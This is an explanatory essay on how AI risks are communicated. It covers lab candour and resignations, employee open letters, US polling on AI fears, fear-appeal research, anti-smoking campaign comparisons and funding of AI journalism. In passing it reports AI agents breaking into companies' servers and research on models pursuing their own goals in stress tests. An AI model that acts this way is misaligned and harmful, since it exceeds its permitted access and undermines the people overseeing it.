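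OpenAI disputed the charge. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but also had to work on solutions, because it puts AI into the world. That is a reasonable aim for a company, but it can still mislead the public if the company publishes findings about productivity freely while withholding those about job losses until it has a solution. The team did publish an estimate that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

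Suppose a company finishes ten studies of AI and jobs, five with good news and five with bad, and publishes all the good ones but only one of the bad. Even if every published study is accurate, readers will see good news in 83% of them, when the share across all ten was 50%. A bookkeeper deciding whether to retrain and a labour ministry planning for unemployment would both get an overly optimistic picture.

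The public evidence for this kind of selection at OpenAI is thin, mainly accounts from unnamed staff and one departing researcher's message. A list of the studies that OpenAI started but did not publish would be much better evidence. OpenAI also runs a programme in which academic economists join the research team part-time and lead their own work. They keep their university posts, so they have less to lose by publishing bad news. If the programme produces findings that embarrass the company, that will answer the charge better than Kwon's message does.

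Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows that speaking out can cost an employee money. After three years training new models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). He still owned shares in OpenAI.

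Coxon gave up the shares by leaving after four months, and anyone who left then would have lost them, whatever their reason. The loss makes him more believable because he no longer gains if Anthropic's value rises, but it doesn't show that the company punished him for speaking. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later. That fear is a prediction, though he had watched the competition from inside the company. Anthropic had recently announced steps to put safety first when it conflicts with speed, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

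Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. He wrote this while working there, a few months before the company sold shares to the public. At least one senior employee evidently felt able to write much more bluntly than the company did in its share-offering document.

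Coxon also said in his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press to sound reasonable, but express them in private. If he is right, they fear ridicule more than lost sales. The public would also be hearing less alarm than insiders feel, whereas the marketing charge implies that it hears more.

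### Whether it helps to speak together

On 28 July 2026, employees of several rival developers published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the statement had 1,224 signatures and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one.

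The 2024 letter had only thirteen signatories. The larger number who signed in 2026 shows how widely people inside the companies share the concern, but it is only weak evidence that employees can now criticise their own employers more safely, because the two documents asked for very different things. The 2024 letter accused AI companies of withholding information and silencing their staff. The 2026 document accused nobody, and an Anthropic researcher who signed it was agreeing with the company's chief executive.

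Joint statements can still make it safer to speak. Suppose 1,000 employees would each sign a letter only if at least 200 colleagues signed too. Nobody would want to go first if the organiser published each name as it came in, but all 1,000 could sign safely if she kept the names private until she had 200. The employees who supported Anthropic against the Pentagon made a similar point about companies, writing that the government was trying to divide the developers by making each fear that the others would give in. This could work only while "none of us know where the others stand", they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Rivals were still tempted, since OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

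Speaking together gave developers limited protection against politicians too. Altman and Musk supported Amodei's call in September. Two days later, Trump attacked the whole idea but accused only Anthropic of wrongdoing.

The best-documented penalties for candour are personal and political. Brundage left OpenAI partly because he could not publish freely, and the president publicly ridiculed a warning that Anthropic's chief executive had just given. The Pentagon dispute and the suspension of models were probably more expensive, but their link to candour is inferred, and the inference is weak for the Pentagon dispute. The economic argument relies most on developers losing customers to quieter rivals, which is also an inference. Anthropic's growth makes it unlikely that general warnings drive away many customers, but it does not show how customers react when a developer describes a specific failure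 of its own model.

A joint statement does little to make it easier for a developer to disclose its own incidents. Rival developers can all sign the same warning about the dangers of AI, so customers can't avoid it by switching between them. But when a model breaks into a company's servers, the model's developer may be the only one who knows, and it has to decide alone whether to tell anyone.

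## Whether telling the public more makes it better prepared

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults, which ended on 20 September 2026, found that 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight. It also found that 73% worried the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Slowing down would be good according to 55% and bad according to 13%, while the rest were unsure or gave no answer.

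Many people have already heard about the dangers of advanced AI, but hearing about a danger isn't enough to prepare them for it. Polls mostly measure worry, and research on warnings suggests that worried people act when they also know something useful to do.

### How worried people are

More Americans dislike AI than like it, however pollsters ask. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly recruited respondents. In Pew Research Center's June survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. When Pew first asked, in 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by only about two to one.

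Answers about the worst outcomes vary much more with the question. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to name three likely causes of human extinction without giving them a list. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) named the problem and asked how concerned people were. Two polls from October 2026 fall in between. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the results of one, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. The other is by Reuters and Ipsos, and CNA ran Reuters' report of it as *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

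| Poll | Respondents and date | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | British adults, 2024 | Named AI, unprompted, among the three likeliest causes of extinction in the next 100 years | 9% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 2,545 US adults, 9–13 October 2026 | The growth of AI brings a "high risk" of human extinction | 33% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | US registered voters, six days to 5 October 2026 | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% |
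| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Verasight | 1,509 US adults, 30 July–4 August 2025 | At least somewhat concerned about losing human oversight of AI | 85% |

One person could give all of these answers without contradicting herself. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that AI ends humanity would agree that it *could* happen and say she was somewhat concerned. But she might not call the risk high, and if a pollster asked her, without suggesting any answers, what might wipe out humanity, she might think of nuclear war and climate change first.

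This also helps explain why accounts of the trend conflict. Some campaigners cite the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to demand action on AI, for a finding that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, two of whose four authors work at Seismic, cites the foundation's 2025 survey as evidence that concern was "holding steady" at around 60%.

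The two statements can't both be true of the same question. A difference in how researchers counted the answers could produce a fall of that size even if nobody had changed their mind. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned, but only 38% were *very* concerned. In Verasight's, leaving out the "somewhat concerned" cuts 85% to 58%. If the 67% included mildly worried people and the 36% did not, the fall would be weak evidence that people had become less worried. This is a guess, and a different mix of countries could also explain the numbers.

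Repeated questions are better evidence of a trend, and they show no collapse. The 62% of voters in October's Reuters/Ipsos poll was about the same as in the August 2025 poll of 4,446 adults, according to Entrepreneur's *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs*. When Reuters/Ipsos asked Americans a similar question in May 2023, 61% thought AI could threaten humanity's future. So the incidents and warnings of summer 2026 do not seem to have persuaded many more people that AI could escape control. Most people open to the idea had apparently accepted it already.

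The evidence is thinner elsewhere. GZERO Media (2026) describes a poll in several countries in which many respondents said AI taking control was a major source of anxiety, with a growing gap between countries.

### Worry about society, less worry about oneself

People worry more about AI's risks to society than to themselves. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40% of Americans thought generative AI, which produces text and images, was very or extremely risky for society, while 23% thought it was that risky for themselves. In the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% called AI bad for society, but half said it was good for them personally.

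A person may reasonably find a chatbot useful at work and still fear what AI will do to elections. But a family that expects AI to harm only other people has little reason to prepare.

People can tell pollsters they are worried about a problem without putting it first. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a set of five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, found that people considered preventing extinction a priority and wanted society to spend much more on it. But the median American put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%, and people thought the chance would have to be higher before preventing extinction became the top priority.

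### Whom people believe

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it.

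Distrust of government depends partly on who runs it. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in government regulation of AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. A different part of the public would probably distrust official warnings about AI after each change of president.

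Independent experts do somewhat better. Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) reports that 55% of respondents trusted independent experts to make sure AI has proper guardrails, 50% trusted technology companies and 42% trusted federal agencies. The figure for companies is about twice the 24% in Quinnipiac's poll who had at least some trust in the companies' leaders. People may think better of a company whose products they use than of the billionaire who runs it, and the survey Axios reported also predates the break-ins of summer 2026.

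People also suspect the companies' motives. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), a May poll of 2,064 adults, large majorities thought AI companies' reasons for encouraging people to use AI included gaining power for themselves and replacing workers. Smaller majorities thought the reasons included advancing science or making tasks easier. People who distrust the companies' motives may suspect that their safety advice is marketing, even when the advice is good.

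### Knowledge and action

To measure preparedness, pollsters would ask people whether they could get their medicines if the hospital's computers were down for three days, how they would check a message supposedly from their bank, and whether they have ever asked a political candidate about AI. Questions about knowledge and action are much less common than questions about worry, and the closest ones cover narrow subjects.

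Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) used a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe to identify the five groups closest to taking civic action on AI. But people who are likely to act politically have not yet done so, and political action is only one part of preparedness. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) touches on self-efficacy, people's confidence in their own ability to act. Americans felt strongly that it was important to be able to tell whether AI had made a picture, video or text, but many were not confident they could.

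GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys, found that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it, but can be more concerned about particular risks. Chapman University's April 2026 survey of 1,221 American adults partly fits this pattern. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that 46% of those who used AI at least weekly were afraid that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. This may be because using AI calms people, or because frightened people avoid it. Either way, making people more afraid would be the wrong goal for a public campaign.

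### How a warning leads to action

The best-known account of why some warnings work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, someone who hears a warning makes two judgements in turn.

1. She judges the threat: how bad it would be, and how likely it is to affect her. If either seems low, she stops paying attention.
2. If the threat seems real, she judges what she can do: whether the recommended action works, and whether she is able to carry it out.

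If a frightened person thinks the action works and is within her power, she tries to control the danger by doing it. Otherwise, she tries to control her fear, for example by avoiding the subject, deciding that the experts are exaggerating or blaming whoever frightened her.

Many AI warnings do badly on both judgements. A headline about the end of civilisation describes an extreme harm, but most readers don't feel it concerns them personally, and it doesn't suggest anything they can do.

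Melanie Tannenbaum and co-authors tested this and rival theories in a 2015 meta-analysis, which pooled results from 127 papers covering more than 27,000 participants. On average, a frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations compared with a milder message or none. If people's answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message ended up more willing to act than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was roughly 0.4 when the message also told people what they could do, and roughly 0.2 when it didn't.

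Suppose that 10,000 of a city's 100,000 households would write down their medicines without prompting, and that readiness to act follows a bell curve, with households acting once they pass a certain point on it. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations would bring the total to about 14,000, and a shift of 0.4 to about 19,000. Adding the advice would more than double the number of extra households that act, from about 4,000 to about 9,000. These figures are optimistic because they assume that a change in attitude carries over fully into behaviour. Even so, more than four in five households would not write down their medicines.

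The meta-analysis found no conditions under which fear appeals reliably backfired, which counts against the model's prediction that warning people of a threat without offering a remedy drives them into denial. A warning without a remedy usually seems to help a little. But the experiments mostly concerned health, where the danger is familiar and the remedy known, so the same effects may not hold for AI. The effects were also larger for things people do once than for things they must keep doing, which suggests that advice to write a list would work better than advice to always be suspicious of phone calls.

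### One warning, written twice

Here is an invented warning that contains only a threat:

> AI could soon launch cyberattacks unlike anything the world has seen. Whole cities could lose essential services.

Here is the same warning with an action:

> Criminals can use AI to find flaws in the software that hospitals and banks rely on. Nobody can say how likely a large attack is here, but one could stop card payments and lock patient records for several days. Tonight, write down every medicine your family takes, with the doses and any allergies. If a doctor can't open your records, the list can help them treat you more safely. If a message asks for your account number, call your bank on the number on the back of your card.

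The second version is less dramatic but more informative about the harm. It describes a danger to the reader's own hospital rather than to "whole cities" and includes a task she can do in ten minutes. It also explains why the list helps, since people are unlikely to follow advice they think is pointless. It states that the odds are unknown, so the writer will not look foolish if the attack never comes.

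Cyberattacks suit this treatment because people already take them seriously. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, more than saw a high risk of job losses (65%) or extinction.

### What experiments with AI messages found

Critics such as Meredith Whittaker say that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from the harms AI does now. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments testing this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about that risk, but no less concerned about present harms.

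So the distraction argument fails for individual readers, at least in the short term. It may still hold for newspapers and parliaments, because front-page space and legislative time are limited. The experiments also measured only concern, so they do not show whether anyone took action after reading the headlines.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* judges messages from a campaigner's point of view, with the aim of mobilising the public in support of regulation. It tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person was shown four messages at a time, 15 times, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs came first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

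They offer three reasons:

- People push away reminders of their own death.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of very fast progress sounds unrealistic.
- People engage more with dangers that they can connect to their own lives.

The paper acknowledges that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected opinion even though it was about mass death. Its explanation is that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities. If this explanation is right, messages about extinction may have more effect after AI has caused a disaster that everyone has seen.

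The test only ranks messages against one another, so the theme that came last could still be persuasive. Everyone might pick a message about jobs over one about extinction even if the first would move 30% of people to sign a petition and the second 28%. Respondents also only said what would persuade them. In the study's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may encourage people to take a course more than to write to a legislator. None of the six themes was cyberattacks or fraud, the risks that households can do the most to protect themselves against.

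A trial of 3,467 British adults by Social Change Lab, a group that studies social movements, looked at behaviour as well. The group's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, outlined experiments with eight versions of a message. In the trial's results, reported in March 2026, environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

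That last result doesn't fit well with research on fear, but the actions were different. Fear may be enough to make someone write down her medicines, whereas people who sign a petition usually think somebody is to blame.

### Whether policymakers should come first

Some advocates would focus mostly on reaching a small number of officials. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that AI policy depends on roughly 100 to 1,000 influential people, and estimates that most have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The author, who runs a think tank that arranges such conversations, tells readers to discount the argument for that reason.

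The essay describes four stages that a policymaker has to go through. She first learns that serious people see a large problem, then becomes convinced of it, then works on it, and finally pushes for safety even when she has to sacrifice something. By the essay's count, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and about three have reached the final stage. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 518 mentioned cyber risks, 32 mentioned biological risks and one mentioned an AI takeover.

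A single conversation changes attitudes little. The essay cites research on deep canvassing, in which volunteers talk with voters on their doorsteps for about ten minutes, and puts the average change in attitude at 0.08 standard deviations. It concludes that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. The need for repetition favors a small audience. Thirty people, each holding eight meetings a week, could hold twenty meetings with each of 1,000 officials in less than two years. A group of similar size could not talk even once with every American household.

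Campaigners for public outreach reply that politicians who have heard the arguments still need a reason to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites research showing that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide it, which gives well-funded lobbyists an advantage. According to the essay on political will, public pressure also matters, but it is mostly independent of the work with officials, which has barely begun.

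Polling offers some support for both sides. In October, 57% of registered voters said in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that the Trump administration had not taken AI risks seriously enough or at all, and majorities in both parties supported stricter regulation. Congress had still not passed such a law. Widespread agreement evidently isn't enough when voters care more about other things, which could be a reason either to make them care more about AI risks or to focus on persuading legislators.

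Whether it is better for preparedness to inform officials or the public first depends on the risk. Officials can order hospitals to keep paper backups, and they can do far more than households about a model that escapes control. But families have to learn for themselves which phone number to trust, and a law made by officials and experts alone would leave everyone else without a say in which risks to accept.

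### Whether early alarm backfires

After the extinction statement of 2023, some people who took the risk seriously worried that it had attracted too much attention too soon. If dangerous AI was still decades away, the public would see several years of useful products and minor harms, and the warnings would start to look silly. People might then stop listening just as the danger became real. Others replied that AI would keep producing surprises, so the public would keep paying attention.

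So far the second group has been closer to the truth. Americans were more worried in 2026 than in 2021, and AI agents had broken into real companies. But three years is a short time to test warnings about a danger that may be twenty years away. Some recent warnings are easier to disprove, such as Amodei's about a swarm of agents, which covered a year at most. If September 2027 passes without one, he can say that the safeguards worked, but many listeners will remember only that the swarm didn't appear by the date he gave.

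A communicator can reduce this risk by saying plainly that nobody knows when the worst could happen, and by recommending steps that are worth taking even if it never does, such as the list of medicines. A family that spent its savings on a bunker would feel cheated if nothing happened.

Alarm could also backfire by making AI a partisan issue. The partisan gap was modest in Pew's June survey, where 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. It was wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a September poll in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. President Trump had called the warnings a hoax days earlier. If Republicans come to see concern about AI as a Democratic position, more such messages could make them less willing to listen. A local bank's advice about bank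 fraud is more likely to reach people in both parties.

### When there is nothing to do at home

The hardest objection to telling the public more concerns loss of control. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports an October poll in which about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. It quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who told the Associated Press that he didn't know where AI would lead, and that "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." In Witte's model, he sees a threat but no way to reduce it.

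He is right that he can't do anything alone. Inventing a household task for him would be dishonest, since keeping cash in a drawer wouldn't protect him from a superintelligent machine. But loss of control is only part of what people fear. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order. A household can take some useful precautions against criminals who use AI.

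The actions people can take against loss of control are political, and a message can suggest specific ones. It could tell Theusch that his state's legislature will vote in March on requiring outside testing of the most powerful models, name his representative and give him a question to ask her. He would probably find asking the question easier than believing it would matter. One letter rarely changes a vote, and federal politicians have so far ignored large majorities. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

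An honest message about AI risks has to show people where public pressure has worked, or at least where a decision is still open. Otherwise, they may hear increasingly accurate descriptions of the danger without becoming better prepared for it.

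## What journalists, academics and civil-society groups can do

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, so an honest warning may do more good coming from someone else. Journalists, academics and civil-society groups (charities, unions, churches and campaign groups) have no AI models to sell. But they still depend on others for money and information, and the public doesn't trust all of them either. Anti-smoking advertising offers a rare test of how much the messenger matters, because a cigarette maker and an independent foundation once ran national campaigns aimed at American teenagers at the same time.

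### Two campaigns against smoking

The tobacco company Philip Morris ran a television campaign called "Think. Don't Smoke" from 1998 to 2002. Its advertisements showed teenage role models explaining why they had decided not to smoke, but did not mention addiction or long-term illness. In February 2000 a non-profit, the American Legacy Foundation, launched a campaign called "truth", in which rebellious teenagers confronted the tobacco industry with facts about its marketing and products. One advertisement, "Body Bags", said that tobacco killed 1,200 people a day.

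Tobacco companies paid for both campaigns but controlled only one. *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking* recounts that in 1998 the companies settled lawsuits by 46 states for $206bn over 25 years, and that part of the money went to setting up the foundation.

*Getting to the truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002) compared the "truth" campaign with Philip Morris's using two telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds, one before "truth" began and one ten months into it. Young people who had seen "truth" held stronger anti-tobacco attitudes than those who had not. Those who had seen Philip Morris's advertisements generally did not, and they were more likely to be open to smoking. Between the two surveys, agreement with several of the central claims of "truth" shifted by 6.6% to 26.4% in the intended direction, according to The Communication Initiative's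 summary of the paper.

Philip Morris reached most of its audience. In the second survey, which covered 6,233 people in this age group, 66% could recall at least one of its advertisements, compared with 75% for "truth". These figures come from a companion report by Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich (2002), *Getting to the Truth*.

The surveys cannot prove that the advertisements caused the differences. A teenager who was already tempted to smoke may have paid more attention to Philip Morris's role models. The response rate was only about 52%, and one of the researchers, Cheryl Healton, was president of the foundation that ran "truth".

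*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) provides better evidence because it followed the same pupils from 2000 to 2002. Of the 34,740 pupils who started, in seven communities, 16,327 completed all three surveys. For each outcome, the researchers looked only at pupils who did not already smoke or intend to, and compared those who often saw a campaign with those who rarely did. An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common among pupils who often saw the campaign.

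| Outcome by the last survey | Odds ratio for "truth" | Odds ratio for "Think. Don't Smoke" |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to smoke soon | 0.48 | 1.76 |
| Had smoked in the past 30 days | 0.75 | No significant link |
| Had smoked on at least 20 of the past 30 days | 0.73 | No significant link |

Suppose 100 in every 1,000 pupils who rarely saw a campaign came to intend to smoke soon. The odds ratios would imply about 51 in 1,000 among those who often saw "truth", and about 164 in 1,000 among those who often saw Philip Morris's campaign.

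The project began as an experiment in which researchers randomly chose some communities to receive extra "truth" advertising. The extra advertising raised awareness only modestly and made no significant difference to smoking-related outcomes, so the figures in the table depend on what pupils remembered seeing. Philip Morris's campaign was not entirely useless, since among pupils at low risk of smoking, those who often saw it were more likely to disapprove of smoking by people their age.

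The review *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010* cites an estimate that the "truth" anti-smoking campaign may have kept as many as 450,000 young people from starting to smoke between 2000 and 2004. But such gains may not last. Florida ended its own "truth" campaign, and *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) found that by 2006 smoking had risen significantly among those aged 16 and over.

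The two campaigns differed in both sponsor and message, so the comparison can't show that teenagers ignored Philip Morris's campaign because of its sponsor; they may have disliked the advertisements. But the sponsor also chose the message. According to *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?*, industry documents show that tobacco companies designed such campaigns mainly for public relations. The companies counted media coverage and tracked their corporate image, but never checked whether fewer young people smoked.

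An AI developer could write good advice about bank fraud, but the tobacco case suggests that it might prefer messages that protect its image and might never find out whether anyone followed them. Developers could still pay for a campaign if someone else controlled the content and measured the results.

The analogy with anti-smoking campaigns has limits, because everyone agreed that teenagers should not smoke, and any teenager could decline a cigarette. AI is useful to many people who also fear it, and experts disagree about the worst dangers. A campaign that attacked AI companies the way the "truth" campaign attacked tobacco companies would quickly become one side in a political fight.

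### What journalists can check

Journalists are best at finding out what a company would rather not announce. The Wall Street Journal's reporters did this with Google's break-ins without needing to run the model.

A reporter can then check the company's account. She could ask the three firms whose systems the model entered whether their records support Google's claim that the model did no damage, and ask an independent security specialist to read those records. She can't test an unreleased model or force anyone to hand over documents, so she depends on leaks, court files and people willing to talk. She also has little hope of verifying a forecast, such as a claim that AI agents could take over the internet within a year, but she can report who made it, what evidence they gave and what would prove it wrong.

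Hashim wrote in *The media reckons with AGI* that most journalists responded to talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with "an eyeroll and a scoff". The article was published in December 2024 by Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about the future of news. He compared this response to the coverage of climate change, in which journalists gave too much weight to deniers for decades after the NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about global warming in 1988. Hashim asked newsrooms to stop dismissing AGI as a marketing stunt, to put far more reporters on AI, and to examine what a world with AGI could look like.

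The comparison with climate change is only partly fair. Newspapers misled readers when they treated a scientific consensus as an open question, but AI researchers disagree about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it would be. A reporter who quotes both sides may be describing the state of knowledge accurately. Hashim's more practical complaint, that important stories went uncovered because newsrooms lacked staff, doesn't depend on who is right about AGI. He had an interest in seeing more of this reporting funded, since he was grants director at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for it.

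By autumn 2026 newsrooms were covering AI risks, and most Americans had followed the news of the companies' calls for slower development. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), a study of AI news around the world, found that North American coverage emphasized cautionary values more than coverage elsewhere did. But the difference shrank substantially when the researchers adjusted for the articles' overall negativity, and North American articles that were not mainly about AI were also more negative than those from other regions. Some of the caution may therefore come from the habits of American journalism rather than from AI itself.

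*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), an analysis of three leading US daily newspapers, found that they were also cautious and emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculation about the future. This finding answers the complaint that the press spreads hype, but such coverage is only part of what Hashim wanted.

News coverage that focuses on the present can help readers prepare. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news coverage with academic papers on AI risk and found that the papers focused more on technical failures, while the news concentrated on tangible harms to society. Deliberate misuse of AI ranked second in the news and third in the papers, and misinformation was also more prominent in the news. Households can do more about misuse and misinformation than about other AI dangers.

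### Whose voices fill the coverage

Communication researchers say that people have "standing" in a public debate when the media let them speak for themselves. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, studied who had standing in newspapers in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. They found that business people and scientists had a lot of standing, that most coverage stressed progress and economic effects, and that the newspapers gave too little space to ethics. But the sample ended on 17 November 2022, thirteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

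A more recent count found an even narrower range of sources. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* examined a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry, and the other 33% came from government, universities, charities and everywhere else. The newspaper had sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles days before the sample began, so a legal dispute with the industry evidently did not stop its reporters from relying on industry sources.

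The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* found that industry accounted for a third of the sources in British coverage of AI in 2018, nearly twice the share of academics.

Some companies also get much more attention than others. Carma, a firm that sells media monitoring, analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 for *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of individual companies and Anthropic 4%. Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders and Dario Amodei 4%. The analysis predates Amodei's 2026 essays, but it suggests that Anthropic's reputation for caution did not bring it much coverage in 2025.

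A reporter's choice of sources affects what readers learn. *Disappointment or hype?* also found that articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. In the hospital example, a reporter who quoted only the AI developer and a security company could explain how the attackers got in, but would miss what hospital staff could tell patients.

Readers may also learn more about what society should do than about what they can do themselves. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal attributed responsibility for ethical problems with generative AI to society more often than to individuals. That is reasonable for loss of control, but an article about voice-cloning fraud should also explain how to verify a caller's identity.

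### Who trains and pays the reporters

A reporter who has never covered AI needs help judging a developer's claims. *When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* (2025) describes a one-day workshop for journalists that FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and the Tarbell Center held in Washington in 2025. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explained why experts disagree so much about when AGI will arrive. Two economists discussed jobs, and Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist, said the near-term danger was more that AI would help unskilled people repeat old weapons programmes than that it would invent new weapons.

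Staff from Anthropic and OpenAI presented research on models that pursue their own goals. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI emphasised that the bad behaviour had appeared in stress tests, which do not resemble ordinary use. Reporters benefit from hearing such detail from the people who did the work, but they also hear the companies' interpretation of it. None of the sessions described covered how to help readers cope with an outage or a fraud.

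The Tarbell fellowship offers much more than a workshop, lasting 12 months and including a nine-month paid placement in a newsroom, according to *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*. Earlier fellows worked at the Guardian, Bloomberg, Time and NBC News. Tarbell has offered stipends of up to $50,000 per fellow and grants of $1,000 to $15,000 for reporting projects. It hopes to have supported 1,000 stories by 2029. Giving each of those stories the largest grant would cost $15m, less than Anthropic's single gift to Public First Action.

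Tarbell's money comes partly from people who want more restrictions on AI. Its donors include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Future of Life Institute (Civic Tech Field Guide, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*). In 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting itself, and NBC then added a disclosure to the article, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025).

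Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the centre kept its funding strictly separate from its fellows' work and never directed coverage. Editors at the host newsrooms supervise the fellows. Tani found that some fellows had written favourably about AI and some had criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still thought editors should think carefully before taking reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor, where he works, had briefly hosted a fellow.

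A firewall can stop donors from choosing stories, but the organisation still selects the fellows. Tarbell says it selects applicants for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. But in its call for applications, Tarbell seeks people who are thinking deeply about transformative AI, and lists driving engagement with policy proposals among the things journalists can do. Such a programme will probably attract more people who already worry about AI. A researcher could look for bias by comparing the fellows' stories with those of other reporters at the same newspapers.

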